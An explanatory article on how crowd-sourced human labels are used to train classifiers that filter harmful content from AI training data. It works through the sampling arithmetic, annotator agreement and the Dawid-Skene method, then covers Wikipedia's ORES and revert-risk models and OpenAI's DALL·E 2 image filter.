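# Crowd-sourced safety labels for AI training data and the classifiers trained on them

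## How sampled human labels become a filter for training data

A pretraining corpus is the large body of text or images that an AI model first learns from, before its developers tune it for use. For language models, most of that text comes from the web, much of it through Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), the technical report on one recent model, lists the model's sources as web pages, code, PDF documents and synthetic data, totaling 20.7 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Some web content is harmful by almost anyone's definition, and a model can learn to reproduce it, so developers try to remove it before training.

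Developers cannot label every document in a web-scale training set by hand. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open language model, describes a starting pool of 252.6 billion web documents. Crude rules (banned words in web addresses, for example) and a filter for English removed 78.5% of them, leaving about 54 billion. A person who judges one document a minute gets through roughly 120,000 in a working year, so reading the remainder once would take some 450,000 person-years.

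In crowd-sourced safety labelling, many people label a small part of the training corpus, and a program extends their judgement to the rest. A project defines harm, draws a random sample of documents, has several annotators (volunteers, paid workers or experts) label each one, and combines their labels into one verdict per document. It uses these verdicts to train a classifier, a program that scores how likely a document is to be harmful. It then picks a threshold, runs the classifier over the whole corpus and removes every document that scores above the threshold. To check what is left, people label an audit sample, a fresh random sample of the remaining documents that is never used for training. The project then collects new labels and repeats the process.

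No published project appears to have run this whole process with volunteers' safety labels on a pretraining corpus. The nearest case is Hugging Face's *fineweb-c* dataset, for which 466 volunteers made 58,188 annotations on pages from a multilingual pretraining corpus. The project asked them to rate how educational each page was and to flag text that was malformed or in the wrong language, but did not ask them about safety.

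### Defining harm

Recall is the share of harmful items that a filter or a person flags; precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful. Both depend on a definition of "harmful", which is usually hardest to apply to documents *about* harm. Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, sort web pages into safe, topical and toxic. A topical page, such as a news report on a riot or a clinical guide to eating disorders, discusses a harm without promoting it. Only toxic pages, which promote harm, should be removed. Given their labelling prompt, the language model GPT-4o identified toxic pages with 87% precision and 79% recall overall, but 73% and 61% on hate and violence. They attribute the weaker result to pages that report a hateful remark or an attack without endorsing it.

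People have the same difficulty when a question is loosely worded. *HPLT 3.0* (Oepen, Arefev and colleagues, 2025) describes a 30-trillion-token collection of web text in almost 200 languages. Speakers of 23 languages checked random samples and, among other things, marked whether each text was "unnatural", as keyword lists and bad machine translation are. One Czech annotator marked 34% of texts as unnatural and another marked 1%. More labelling would not fix this disagreement, because the two annotators understood the question differently.

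### Random samples and targeted samples

In a random sample, every document in the corpus has the same chance of selection, so the share of harmful documents in the sample estimates the base rate, their share in the whole corpus. Suppose a corpus has 1 billion documents, of which 0.5%, or 5 million, are harmful. A random sample of 10,000 will contain about 50 of them. The standard error is √(0.005 × 0.995 / 10,000), about 0.07 percentage points, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.36% to 0.64%, or from 3.6 to 6.4 million documents. The width of the interval relative to the estimate depends mainly on the number of harmful documents in the sample, and hardly at all on the size of the corpus.

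Real samples are often much smaller. The speakers who checked HPLT 3.0 read an average of 348 documents per language. Oepen and colleagues give an interval of 0 to 2% for pornography in English, which means up to 360 million of the collection's 18 billion English documents. Such intervals also account only for sampling error. For unnatural text in Czech, the published interval is 24 to 30%, but the two labellers' rates differed by far more than that.

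For harm more broadly, Mendu and colleagues found toxic content on 4.1% of pages from Common Crawl, and on 2.1% from C4 and 3.9% from FineWeb, which were both already filtered. They sampled a million pages from each corpus, so sampling error is negligible. But GPT-4o labeled the pages, and if it wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary pages, those errors would make up nearly a quarter of the toxic pages reported for Common Crawl.

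In a targeted sample, the project looks for harmful items instead of drawing pages at random. To test their prompt, Mendu and colleagues first ran a deliberately over-inclusive prompt on a million random pages, which left about 50,000 candidates. From these they picked 491 pages across a range of topics, including some unrelated pages, for two in-house experts to label. The set has 43 toxic labels for hate and violence. At the 0.2% rate they found in Common Crawl, a random sample of 491 pages would have held about one. Active learning, in which the current classifier selects what people label next, is also a targeted method. The share of harmful items in a targeted sample depends on how hard the project looked for them, so it can't be used to estimate how common they are.

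### Three annotators and a vote

The arithmetic so far relies on the labels being correct. Suppose instead that three annotators read each of the 10,000 documents, and that each annotator catches 85% of the harmful documents (the recall) and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones (the false-positive rate). One annotator alone would flag about 43 harmful documents and 498 safe ones.

Majority vote, the simplest way to combine labels, accepts whatever two of the three chose. If the annotators err independently, the vote catches a harmful document with probability 0.85³ + 3 × 0.85² × 0.15, which is 94%. It wrongly flags a safe one with probability 0.05³ + 3 × 0.05² × 0.95, or 0.7%. That looks like a great improvement, and it is. Yet safe documents outnumber harmful ones by 199 to 1, so 0.7% of them is still more than 94% of the harmful ones:

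| Votes for "harmful" | Harmful documents | Safe documents | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 31 | 1 | 96% |
| 2 | 16 | 71 | 19% |
| 1 | 3 | 1,347 | 0.2% |
| 0 | under 1 | 8,531 | about 0% |

The vote labels about 119 documents "harmful", but only 47 of them (39%) actually are. Estimating the base rate directly from these labels would give 1.2% instead of 0.5%, well outside the interval computed above. If a classifier were trained on these labels, most of its "harmful" examples would be harmless documents.

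The positives therefore need a second check. The table shows that unanimous flags are nearly all correct and that the errors are concentrated in the 87 documents with a split vote, few enough for an expert to read in an afternoon. Accepting a flag from any one annotator would instead catch almost every harmful document, but it would also flag 1,419 safe ones. Hugging Face leaves the choice to the user by recording both whether anyone flagged a page as problematic and how far the annotators agreed.

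The benefit of a second round of labeling depends heavily on whether the panels err independently. If a second panel of three reread all 119 positives and erred independently of the first, it would leave 44 harmful documents and at most one safe one. Now suppose that 1% of the safe documents, about 100 in the sample, are news reports of the kind that troubled Mendu and colleagues, and that any given annotator mislabels each one half the time, with the average false-positive rate still at 5%. The second panel then lets through about 25 safe documents, nearly all of them news reports, and precision after two rounds is 64% instead of the 99% expected under independence. For documents that mislead most readers, a better guideline would help more than additional readers of the same kind.

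Many projects report agreement, how often annotators give the same item the same label, as evidence that their labels are good. Since most items in a skewed sample are safe, annotators will often agree by chance, so researchers usually adjust for this. They subtract the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then divide by one minus the agreement expected by chance. A score of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. In the example, any two annotators agree on 90% of documents, chance alone would give 89.8%, and the adjusted score is 0.06. The same annotators, who each catch 85% of the harmful documents, look excellent by raw agreement and worthless by the adjusted score.

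Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, argue that high adjusted agreement is neither necessary nor sufficient for good labels. Two annotators who make the same mistake also agree. In one collection of names, annotators tended to miss the same hard cases, which raised their agreement. The two experts who labelled the 491 pages for Mendu and colleagues reached a respectable adjusted agreement of 0.77, but on a set rich in harmful pages. The figure would probably have been lower on a random sample, even with the same experts.

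### The Dawid-Skene method

Majority vote counts every annotator equally and ignores the base rate. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) offers an alternative that estimates each observer's reliability from the pattern of answers alone. The method came from medicine, where several doctors may record the same patient's history differently and nobody knows the true answer.

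For a yes-or-no safety label, the unknowns are the base rate of harmful documents, how often each annotator flags a harmful document, and how often each flags a safe one. The computation starts from a rough guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote, and then alternates between two steps.

1. Treat the current guess as the truth. Work out from it the base rate and each annotator's two numbers.
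2. Use those numbers to work out afresh, for every document, the probability that it is harmful. Multiply the base rate by the chance that each annotator would have answered as they did if the document were harmful. Do the same for "safe", and compare the two products.

The steps repeat until the estimates stop changing. If an annotator often disagrees with the current consensus, their labels get less weight, which changes the consensus and then everyone's estimated reliability.

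Passonneau and Carpenter give an example in which the method overturns a majority vote. In terms of safety, suppose 20% of documents are harmful, and two annotators flag a document that a third passes. The first two flag 75% and 65% of harmful documents, but also 40% and 30% of safe ones. The third is more accurate, flagging 90% of harmful documents and 20% of safe ones. If the document is harmful, the base rate times the probabilities of the three labels is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975. If it is safe, the product is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768. The probability that the document is harmful is the first product divided by the sum of both, or 11%.

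The method also handles annotators who answer without reading. If an annotator flags 10% of harmful documents and 10% of safe ones, each of their answers multiplies both products by the same factor, which cancels out. A biased annotator who consistently flags too many documents is still useful because the method estimates the excess and corrects for it.

In the corpus with a 0.5% base rate, the method would treat a two-to-one vote for "harmful" as probably a false alarm, since only 19% of such documents are harmful. Choosing the likelier label for each document would therefore reduce recall from 94% to 61%. It is better to keep the probabilities, which correctly add up to about 50 harmful documents over the sample and also identify the split votes for review. Soft labels, which keep the spread of annotators' answers, are another way to avoid forcing a single label on each document. All this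 assumes that the method has estimated the annotators' reliability well, and 50 harmful documents provide little data for that. Even if the true labels were known, a recall of 85% measured on 50 items would be uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way.

*Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2013) compares plain voting with the Dawid-Skene estimate and finds conditions under which voting is better. With very many spammers, Dawid-Skene does better because it finds the few competent workers whom a vote would outnumber. But when there are two types of item and workers are expert in only one, voting still works and Dawid-Skene fails, because it puts most weight on specialists in one type and mislabels the other. A project that puts hate speech and medical misinformation under a single label "harmful" risks this failure, and would do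 better to run the method on each harm separately.

The basic method also ignores the fact that some documents are harder to label than others. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes an extension called GLAD, which gives each annotator an ability α and each item an easiness β. The probability of a correct label is then 1 / (1 + exp(−αβ)). When β is near zero, this probability is close to one half, whatever the annotator's ability. GLAD therefore models the misleading news report better than a fixed error rate does, but it does not model a document that most people mislabel.

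The method needs at least three annotators unless it has outside information. Two annotators' yes-or-no answers yield three independent proportions, but the method has five unknowns to fit. With three annotators, there are seven of each. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) applies the method to only two annotators, both language models, and starts it from 400 human labels. Its estimates therefore also depend on those labels and on built-in assumptions that the models are more often right than wrong.

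### Training the classifier and setting the threshold

A random sample is good for measurement but contains too few harmful documents for training. The 10,000 documents, with three labels each, yield about 50 harmful examples. Finding 1,000 at random would take 200,000 documents and 600,000 labels, about ten times as many as the FineWeb-C volunteers gave. Projects therefore train largely on targeted samples. But a classifier trained on data in which one document in three is harmful will give scores that are too high for a corpus in which one in 200 is, so the threshold has to be set using a random sample.

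Published results can mislead in the same way. A Hugging Face employee used volunteers' FineWeb-C labels to train a demonstration classifier that flags garbled or wrong-language pages in Danish and Swedish. Hugging Face's *scandi-fine-web-cleaner* page reports 95.2% precision and 70.2% recall, and according to the company's announcement, the model can process the more than 43 million Danish documents in the corpus with little computing power. The scores are consistent with a test set of 400 pages, 57 of them problematic, in which the classifier caught 40 of the problematic pages and wrongly flagged 2 of the other 343. About one page in seven in that set was problematic. In a corpus where only one page in 200 was, the same error rates would give a precision of 38%. The recall figure is also uncertain because it rests on 57 pages, and it could plausibly be anything from 58% to 82%.

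Suppose a safety classifier filters a corpus of a billion documents, 5 million of them harmful, with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. It removes 4.5 million harmful documents and 9.95 million safe ones, a precision of 31%, and leaves 500,000 harmful documents in the corpus. A higher threshold might lower recall to 70% and the false-positive rate to 0.1%. Precision would rise to 78%, and the classifier would remove fewer than a million safe documents but leave 1.5 million harmful ones.

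For a pretraining corpus the first setting may well be better, since losing 1% of the safe text matters little to a developer, although a classifier does not remove safe text evenly across subjects. A filter can have a tiny false-positive rate overall and still remove most of what a corpus has on one subject. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) reports a check of the 32,870 French pages, out of 52 million, that a blocklist of websites had marked as adult. Most of the first 100 were pornographic, but many were educational. Of the marked pages, 1,063 (3.2%) came from a single site, tetu.com, which the check used as a probe for LGBTQI+ content.

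### Auditing what is left

A check of flagged documents, like the one on the French pages, measures precision but doesn't show what the filter missed. To estimate that, people have to label an audit sample of the documents that remain. Because unsafe documents are rare, they have to label many to be confident that the filter missed few.

Suppose annotators read 3,000 randomly sampled documents from the filtered corpus and find nothing harmful. If a share p of the corpus is harmful, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p = 0.1%. The clean audit therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the harmful share is below about 0.1%. This is an instance of the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper limit at about 3/n when n sampled documents are all clean. In a corpus of nearly a billion documents, a limit of 0.1% allows up to about 1 million harmful ones. The filter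 in the example leaves half that number, and an audit of 3,000 documents would have a greater than one in five chance of finding none of them.

To bring the limit down to 100,000 documents, annotators would have to read 30,000 and find no harmful ones. Three annotators with the error rates used above would wrongly flag about 22 documents in a harmless sample of 3,000, so even a harmless sample would need a second review before anyone could call it clean. Any harmful documents the annotators miss would raise the true limit further.

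Audits of web corpora have mostly used far smaller samples, because their makers were checking language and text quality. *MADLAD-400* (2023) inspected 20 documents for each of 498 languages. Finding no pornography in 20 documents is compatible with a rate of up to 14%. For *Quality at a Glance* (2021), speakers read up to 100 lines per language in each corpus and also flagged offensive or pornographic content. Finding none in 100 lines is compatible with a rate of up to 3%. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) audits the previous version of HPLT, using 50 documents for each language and group of web crawls, and acknowledges that the intervals are too wide for conclusions about single languages. Samples of this size are large enough to reveal that a "Bosnian" corpus is mostly Serbian, but too small to tell us much about a harm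 that affects one page in a thousand.

The rule applies to perfect scores too. Mendu and colleagues selected candidates with an over-inclusive prompt that had caught all of about 200 harmful pages in a trial, but its miss rate on similar pages could still be 1.5%. They had found the trial pages through search engines, so the trial is weaker evidence about harmful pages that nobody would think to search for.

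Relabelling lets a project correct its classifier after an audit. The misses found in an audit are valuable training examples, and old labels become less reliable through drift, as the data or the idea of what is harmful changes. The new labels have to come from people if they are to correct the classifier, because self-training, in which a classifier learns from labels it produced itself, can carry its errors forward. Once a project trains on its audit sample, it can no longer use that sample to test the classifier, so the next round needs a new one. At three labels per document, an audit of 3,000 documents takes 9,000 labels, equal to about 15% of the number that the FineWeb-C volunteers contributed.

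## Wikipedia's crowd and volunteer labels

Two projects on Wikipedia have carried out most of the process described above. In each, people labelled a sample, and a classifier trained on their labels scored the rest. One project paid crowd workers to identify personal attacks in discussions between editors. The other, a service called ORES, used labels from volunteer editors to learn which edits damage articles. Neither was built to filter training data for AI models. The classifiers score comments and edits, and in most uses a person reviews what they flag. But the projects show how well a classifier can stand in for the people who labelled its examples, and ORES ran long enough to show what happens to the labels over time.

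### Ten crowd workers per comment

Every Wikipedia article and every user has a talk page for discussion. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) set out to measure how many of the comments on these pages are personal attacks. They collected 63 million comments from 2004 to 2015. Because editors often delete attacks soon after they appear, a snapshot of the pages would have missed many, so the team rebuilt the comments from each page's edit history.

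The researchers first drew 37,611 comments at random, but only 0.9% of them, about 340, were attacks. That was too few for training, so they added 78,126 comments by users whom administrators had blocked for personal attacks, taking five comments from around the time of each block. Of these, 16.9%, about 13,200, were attacks. Blocked users therefore supplied over 97% of the attacks in the labelled data.

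That could have been a serious weakness. Administrators can only block users they notice, and the team later found that fewer than one attack in five led to a warning or a block within a week. A classifier could have learned to spot only the kind of attack that gets people blocked. To test for this, the team compared the rate of attacks found by the classifier with the rate found by people, across different years, anonymous and registered authors, and newer and older accounts. The two rates were close enough for the team to go ahead.

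At least ten workers on the CrowdFlower platform judged each comment, giving more than 1.1 million judgements in total, about 20 times as many as the FineWeb-C volunteers gave. Workers had to pass a ten-question test, and further test questions were mixed in with the real ones. These checks removed only about the worst 2%. Agreement between workers, adjusted for chance, was 0.45, which Wulczyn and colleagues describe as in line with other crowdsourced studies of online abuse. One worker's answer was therefore fairly weak evidence of what another would say, so the number of workers per comment mattered. Wulczyn and colleagues stopped at ten because further judgements improved the combined label very little.

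The workers' disagreement was useful for training. The team trained each version of the classifier twice, once on the majority verdict and once on soft labels, which record the share of workers who saw an attack. Soft labels gave better results for every version, even when the task was to predict the majority verdict. A comment that six out of ten workers call an attack probably differs from one that all ten call an attack.

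The team compared the classifier with people on 8,000 comments held out of training, half from the random sample and half from blocked users. They gathered 20 judgements on each comment, treated ten as the truth, and used between one and ten of the others as a panel. They then measured how well the panel and the classifier each predicted that truth. In the table, AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless comment, and the rank correlation compares the scores with the share of workers who judged the comment an attack.

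| Predictor | AUC | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 worker | 88.5% | 0.54 |
| 3 workers | 95.5% | 0.65 |
| 5 workers | 97.1% | 0.68 |
| 10 workers | 98.5% | 0.71 |
| Classifier | 97.2% | 0.66 |

For a single worker who answers yes or no, AUC is the average of the share of attacks and the share of harmless comments that the worker labels correctly. These workers scored 88.5%, slightly below the 90% that the hypothetical annotators in the previous section would score.

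The classifier beat a panel of three on both measures, and the team concluded that running it over all 63 million comments was as good as having three workers read each one. That fairly summarizes the table, but the comparison slightly favors the classifier. Three yes-or-no answers can produce only four different scores, so a panel leaves many comments tied, which lowers its AUC. The reference labels also came from ten more workers in the same pool. If most workers misread a certain kind of comment, a classifier that makes the same mistake is marked correct.

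Ranking comments well is also easier than labelling them correctly when attacks are so rare. For their analysis, Wulczyn and colleagues chose the threshold that produces equally many false alarms and misses, so that the number of flagged comments equals the number of attacks. This works for counting attacks, but precision and recall were both 63%. In 2015 the classifier flagged about 17,700 comments, or 0.8% of 2.2 million. About 6,600 of these were harmless at that precision, and the classifier missed roughly as many real attacks. A filter with the same threshold would have deleted the harmless comments and left up more than a third of the attacks.

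Scoring every comment from 2015 let the team study patterns that a random sample with 340 attacks could barely show. Anonymous users' comments were six times as likely to be attacks as registered users' comments (3.1% against 0.5%), but registered users wrote most of the attacks because they wrote far more comments. Almost 80% of attacks came from more than 9,000 users who made fewer than five each, while 34 users who made over 20 each made almost 9%. Attacks also clustered, as 15.6% of the comments immediately before and after an attack were attacks too, compared with 0.7% of those around comments that weren't attacks.

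Some of these findings depend on which comments the classifier mislabeled. For 11.3% of flagged comments, administrators warned or blocked the commenter within a week. The team divided this by the classifier's precision to estimate that 17.9% of true attacks were followed by a sanction, which assumes that every sanction followed a true attack. If some followed comments flagged by mistake, the real figure is lower, so "fewer than one in five" seems correct.

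A larger doubt is about who did the labelling. Wulczyn and colleagues knew little about their 4,053 workers and acknowledge that Wikipedia's own community might interpret "personal attack" differently. ORES avoided this problem by asking Wikipedia editors to label the data.

### Volunteer editors and ORES

Edits to Wikipedia go live immediately, and volunteers called patrollers check them afterwards. Halfaker and Geiger (2019), in *ORES*, estimate that reviewing all 290,000 daily edits across the language editions would take 483 hours of work a day, even at ten edits a minute. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia's servers, introduced ORES in 2015 to score edits within seconds so that patrollers could concentrate on suspicious ones. MIT Technology Review's *Artificial intelligence aims to make Wikipedia friendlier and better* (2015) lists four supported languages: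 English, Portuguese, Turkish and Persian. ORES later grew to 110 classifiers for 44 languages, including some that grade whole articles.

Volunteers labeled batches of past edits in a web tool called Wiki Labels. They judged whether each edit was damaging and whether its author had acted in good faith. Patrollers prompted the second question by telling the ORES team that they wanted to respond very differently to vandals and to newcomers who had broken a rule by mistake. A single label for damage would not have distinguished the two. With both labels, the team could train two classifiers, so patrollers could look for vandalism alone or find well-meaning newcomers who needed help. Wiki Labels also hid the author of each edit to reduce bias against certain kinds of editor.

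Each language community ran its own campaign. A checklist for Finnish on Wikimedia Phabricator, the foundation's public task tracker, includes translating the form, listing trusted user groups, running a script that pre-labels edits, and loading a sample of 20,000 edits into the tool. The Romanian campaign used a sample of 5,000. Its organisers, also writing on Phabricator, decided to exclude edits by trusted groups such as patrollers, so volunteers spent their time on edits by less established users.

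Local campaigns let each community apply its own standards, but volunteers had little time, and Wiki Labels gave each edit to only one volunteer. Kuo, Kim and colleagues (2024) object in *Wikibench* that having one label per edit makes it unclear how far the labels reflect the community's view rather than one person's. The previous section's methods for combining labels also can't be used here, because they need several labels per item.

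A developer on Wikimedia Phabricator found 203 edits in the 2015 English labels that were marked as harmless but made in bad faith, a combination that should have been impossible. The form used yes-or-no questions, and "yes" meant a bad edit on the question about damage but a good one on the question about faith. The team replaced the buttons with "damaging" or "good" and "good-faith" or "bad-faith". The 203 edits may have made up a fifth or more of all those labelled as bad faith, since the labelled set for the English damage classifier had only 743 damaging edits. The same mistake on real vandalism would have produced "damaging, but in good faith", which nobody would have questioned because it is a valid answer.

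That English set contained 19,445 edits. Halfaker and Geiger report that the classifier caught 412 of the 743 damaging ones, a recall of 55%, and that about a third of its flags were correct. With a lower threshold it caught 75% of damaging edits, but only about 22% of its flags were correct. The lower threshold was still useful to patrollers, who could skip about 88% of all edits, see three quarters of the damaging ones, and lose only a few seconds to each false alarm.

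The same classifier did much worse when no one checked its flags. A volunteer on Spanish Wikipedia wrote PatruBOT, a program that automatically undid any edit scoring above a threshold. The threshold was far too low, and confused editors asked the ORES team why the system rated their work badly. Editors collected examples of the bot's mistakes on a wiki page, agreed that there were too many, and had an administrator block it. A successor, SeroBOT, took over in 2018 with a higher threshold. A filter on a training corpus also removes items without review, but people whose web pages it removed would never notice and complain.

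Complaints did a great deal to improve ORES. On Italian Wikipedia, a volunteer named Rotpunkt set up a page where patrollers could report false alarms, and within hours they were sorting the reports by theme. One theme was edits that corrected the verb "to have". Vandals in many languages type "haha", so ORES treated "ha" as a sign of damage, but in Italian "ha" means "has". The developers took "ha" off the Italian list and kept "hahaha". They say they might never have found the problem without the reports. A test on held-out labels would have shown only some unexplained false positives.

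Users also reported that ORES scored anonymous editors too harshly. To investigate, the team rescored the same edits as if an anonymous user had made each one. The linear support vector machine then in use classified nearly all of them as damaging. A gradient boosting classifier could still distinguish good edits from bad, and the later English damage classifier used gradient boosting.

### Why the campaigns stalled

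Such repairs could fix a classifier's features or algorithm but did not supply new labels. *Complete viwiki edit quality campaign* (Halfak, 2016) records that volunteers in the Vietnamese campaign took five or six years to label 4,916 of a planned 5,000 edits. (Halfak is Aaron Halfaker's user name.) When they finished in 2021, one of them warned that the data was probably not good enough. The volunteer estimated that 50 to 70% of the edits came from bots, which should not have been in the sample, and that a batch of about 100 had contained at most five damaging edits. Halfaker suggested that the bots might be there because the sample was old, and proposed training a model on it anyway while the team drew a new sample. In October 2026 the task was still open, at the lowest priority.

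Kuo and colleagues interviewed eight Wikipedians who had used, built or labelled data for the site's AI tools. The interviewees thought that Wiki Labels had failed to catch on largely because patrollers, who were already judging edits all day, had to go to a separate website and judge old edits again. One interviewee used the image of "sticking a waterwheel in a river" to describe recording people's judgements as they patrol.

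### Learning from reverts

Wikimedia has since replaced ORES with Lift Wing, a general service for hosting machine-learning models. Wikimedia told users that every ORES model would be available there, but the developers put their effort into a new family of models called revert risk. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Help migrate WikiLoop* describes these as a more precise alternative to the ORES models. A revert-risk model predicts whether another editor will undo an edit. Its labels are the reverts already recorded in each page's history, so no one has to run a labeling campaign.

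Members of Wikimedia's machine-learning team explained the change on a mailing list in September 2023. Chris wrote that years of work on separate models for each community had reached only about 33 of 330 wikis. Luca Toscano added that most of the damage and good-faith models were trained on data that was years old, and that the team had never retrained them. A small team could not keep hundreds of models up to date, but it could manage a few that covered many languages.

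*Fair multilingual vandalism detection system for Wikipedia* (Trokhymovych, Aslam and colleagues, 2023) describes one such model, built for 47 languages. Its main training set has 8.6 million edits from the first half of 2022, 8% of which someone had reverted. The Vietnamese volunteers, by comparison, took at least five years to produce fewer than 5,000 labels. The model combines a language model's output for the changed text with facts about the edit and its author, such as whether the author was anonymous.

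Reverts needed some cleaning before they could serve as labels. When a vandal and a patroller keep undoing each other's changes, about half of the reverted edits are attempts to remove vandalism. A model trained on these edits would learn to flag repairs as suspicious. Trokhymovych and colleagues therefore dropped any revert that the next edit reverted.

They tested the model on more than a million edits from the following week, and compared it with ORES on the languages that ORES covered:

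| Model | AUC | Precision at 75% recall | How many times as often it flags anonymous edits as registered ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every anonymous edit | 0.75 | 7% | not applicable |
| ORES | 0.84 | 22% | 20.0 |
| New model without facts about the author | 0.84 | 20% | 3.1 |
| New model with facts about the author | 0.88 | 28% | 9.5 |

The strongest argument for learning from reverts is that communities that had never run a labeling campaign got a classifier about as good as everyone else's. The full model's AUC was 0.87 on the languages that ORES did not cover.

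The comparison with ORES is less convincing. The test counted an edit as bad if somebody had reverted it. The new model was trained to predict reverts, while the ORES model was trained to predict which edits volunteers would label as damaging. When an edit's label and its revert status differed, ORES was marked wrong for predicting the label correctly. Halfaker argued in the 2023 exchange that a revert is a poor signal of damage and that the new models no longer separated vandalism from honest mistakes. He cited preliminary results in which revert risk did significantly worse than the old models for patrolling English Wikipedia. Toscano replied that the people who had moved their tools to revert risk were very happy with it and that none had asked to switch back. This is some evidence that the new models are useful, but users may not notice bad edits that a filter misses. A fair test would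 score both models on fresh edits that editors had labelled for damage without seeing who made them.

### What a revert leaves out

A revert shows that somebody undid an edit but not why. Kuo and colleagues note that editors revert changes for reasons other than damage. They also note that past decisions show how a community has behaved, errors included, while labels requested from its members can show how they think it *ought* to decide. A missing revert is even harder to interpret, because a patroller may have approved the edit or nobody may have looked at it. In the data that Trokhymovych and colleagues collected, the share of reverted edits ranged from 1% on Esperanto Wikipedia to 27% on Hindi Wikipedia. They show that wikis with more anonymous editors tend to have more reverts, but some of the gap could come from how closely each community patrols. If so, a model trained on reverts treats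 unpatrolled damage as good editing.

Reverts also reintroduce a bias that Wiki Labels was designed to prevent. Volunteers using Wiki Labels could not see who had made an edit, but patrollers usually can. In the test data, editors reverted anonymous edits 7.9 times as often as registered ones. Trokhymovych and colleagues treat that ratio as the standard of fairness, by which the full model, at 9.5, is slightly biased and ORES, at 20.0, is very biased. But if patrollers are harsher on anonymous editors than their edits deserve, the 7.9 includes that prejudice, and a model that matched it would reproduce it. The version of the model without information about the editor had a ratio of 3.1 and still equalled ORES on AUC.

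Earlier classifiers also influence the labels. Wikimedia had built ORES scores into the list of recent changes that patrollers work from, and bots such as SeroBOT undo edits based on a score alone. Patrollers were probably less likely to check an edit that ORES rated as harmless, and so less likely to revert it. Trokhymovych and colleagues removed edits made by bots from their data, but they do not mention removing human edits that a bot had reverted. Some of their labels may therefore repeat ORES's predictions. In 2023 Chris expected Automoderator, a tool that reverts edits automatically, to use a revert-risk model. If future models learn from Automoderator's reverts, that is self-training, even though every label looks like a normal event in a page's history. Wikimedia could avoid this by leaving automatic reverts out of the training data and having people label a small random sample of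 edits.

Wikibench, built by Kuo and colleagues, is meant to collect deliberate labels during ordinary patrolling. On the page where patrollers compare the old and new versions of an article, a panel lets them record whether the edit is damaging, whether it was in good faith and how confident they are. Several people can label the same edit, each keeping an individual label while they settle on a shared one through discussion, which Wikipedia's rules favor over voting. The team tested it with 12 editors for a week on English Wikipedia and reports that the labels captured both consensus and disagreement. But these editors had agreed to submit at least ten labels a day on five days of the week, and most or all were paid for taking part, so the trial provides little evidence about whether volunteers would keep labeling for years. The labels were also intended for testing classifiers, which requires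 far fewer labels than training them.

The revert approach would be hard to copy for a pretraining corpus because most web pages have no patrollers and nobody can revert them. Votes on sites such as Reddit and Stack Overflow are the nearest equivalent, but Kuo and colleagues point out that people also downvote posts for reasons unrelated to the rules.

Wikimedia's researchers still use reverts as labels. *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (2025) applies the approach to Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia. It lists over-reliance on automatic detection and weaker performance in underrepresented languages among the risks, and warns that vandals could use the public code and data to design edits that get past the model. Outsiders may find it harder to tell what is now in use, because the machine-learning team's public pages had had no substantial update since 2023 or 2024, according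 to a Wikimedia Phabricator task as of August 2026. One page still stated that ORES "hosts about 110 machine learning models".

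## OpenAI's filters and the people who labelled for them

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has used classifiers trained on human labels to delete training data automatically, whereas on Wikipedia a person usually checked what the classifiers flagged. Its best-documented filter is the one for DALL·E 2, a 2022 model that generates images from written descriptions. The model learned from hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet, and OpenAI wanted to remove those that showed graphic violence or sexual content.

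### The DALL·E 2 image filter

OpenAI first defined each category and gathered a few hundred examples, some that fitted the definition and some that didn't. It trained a first classifier on these, then improved it through active learning, in which the classifier helped choose images for people to label. OpenAI used two methods of choosing images, each aimed at a different kind of error.

To reduce false positives, the team set the threshold so low that the classifier caught nearly every harmful test image, along with many harmless ones. People then labelled the flagged images. Most were harmless, and adding them to the training data as negative examples taught the classifier to stop flagging similar pictures. The labellers also saw fewer harmful images than they would have with a higher threshold, but they never saw the harmful images that scored below the threshold.

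To find such misses, the team trained hundreds of versions of the classifier, each on a different part of the labelled data, and tested each version on the part it had not trained on. Some images that people had labelled harmful kept getting low scores, which suggested that the classifier missed images of that kind. The team searched the unlabelled collection for the most similar images and sent those to the labellers. Each round of training and searching took minutes on OpenAI's computers.

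The search for similar pictures starts from harmful images that someone has already labelled. If the labelled set contained no example of a particular kind of violence, both methods would probably miss it. A random sample of low-scoring images could have revealed the gap, but OpenAI's account of the filter mentions no such sample and gives no figure for recall.

For the final pass over the whole dataset, OpenAI chose a threshold that favored recall over precision. The filter removed about 5% of the images, most of which did not break the content policy. Even if the dataset held only 200 million images, the filter discarded more than 5 million harmless ones. OpenAI defended the choice by arguing that a developer can always train a model on more data later, but making it forget something is much harder.

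That argument is weaker when the filter removes far more of one subject than another, because somebody has to notice the gap before adding data to fill it.

### How the filter changed what was left

To test the filter, OpenAI trained one copy of GLIDE, an earlier image model, on the full dataset and another on the filtered version. The second copy produced less explicit material when asked for it, as the team had hoped, but it also responded differently to harmless requests. Given the prompt "a ceo", the copy trained on the full dataset produced more men than women, while the copy trained on filtered data produced almost only men.

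OpenAI suggested two causes. The original images may have shown women in sexualized contexts more often than men, and the classifier may have been more likely to flag pictures of women. To measure the effect, the team counted words in the captions before and after filtering. The filter cut the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%, so the ratio of "woman" to "man" fell by about 9%. That shift is modest compared with the change in the pictures of CEOs, which suggests that an average over all captions can hide much larger changes within one subject.

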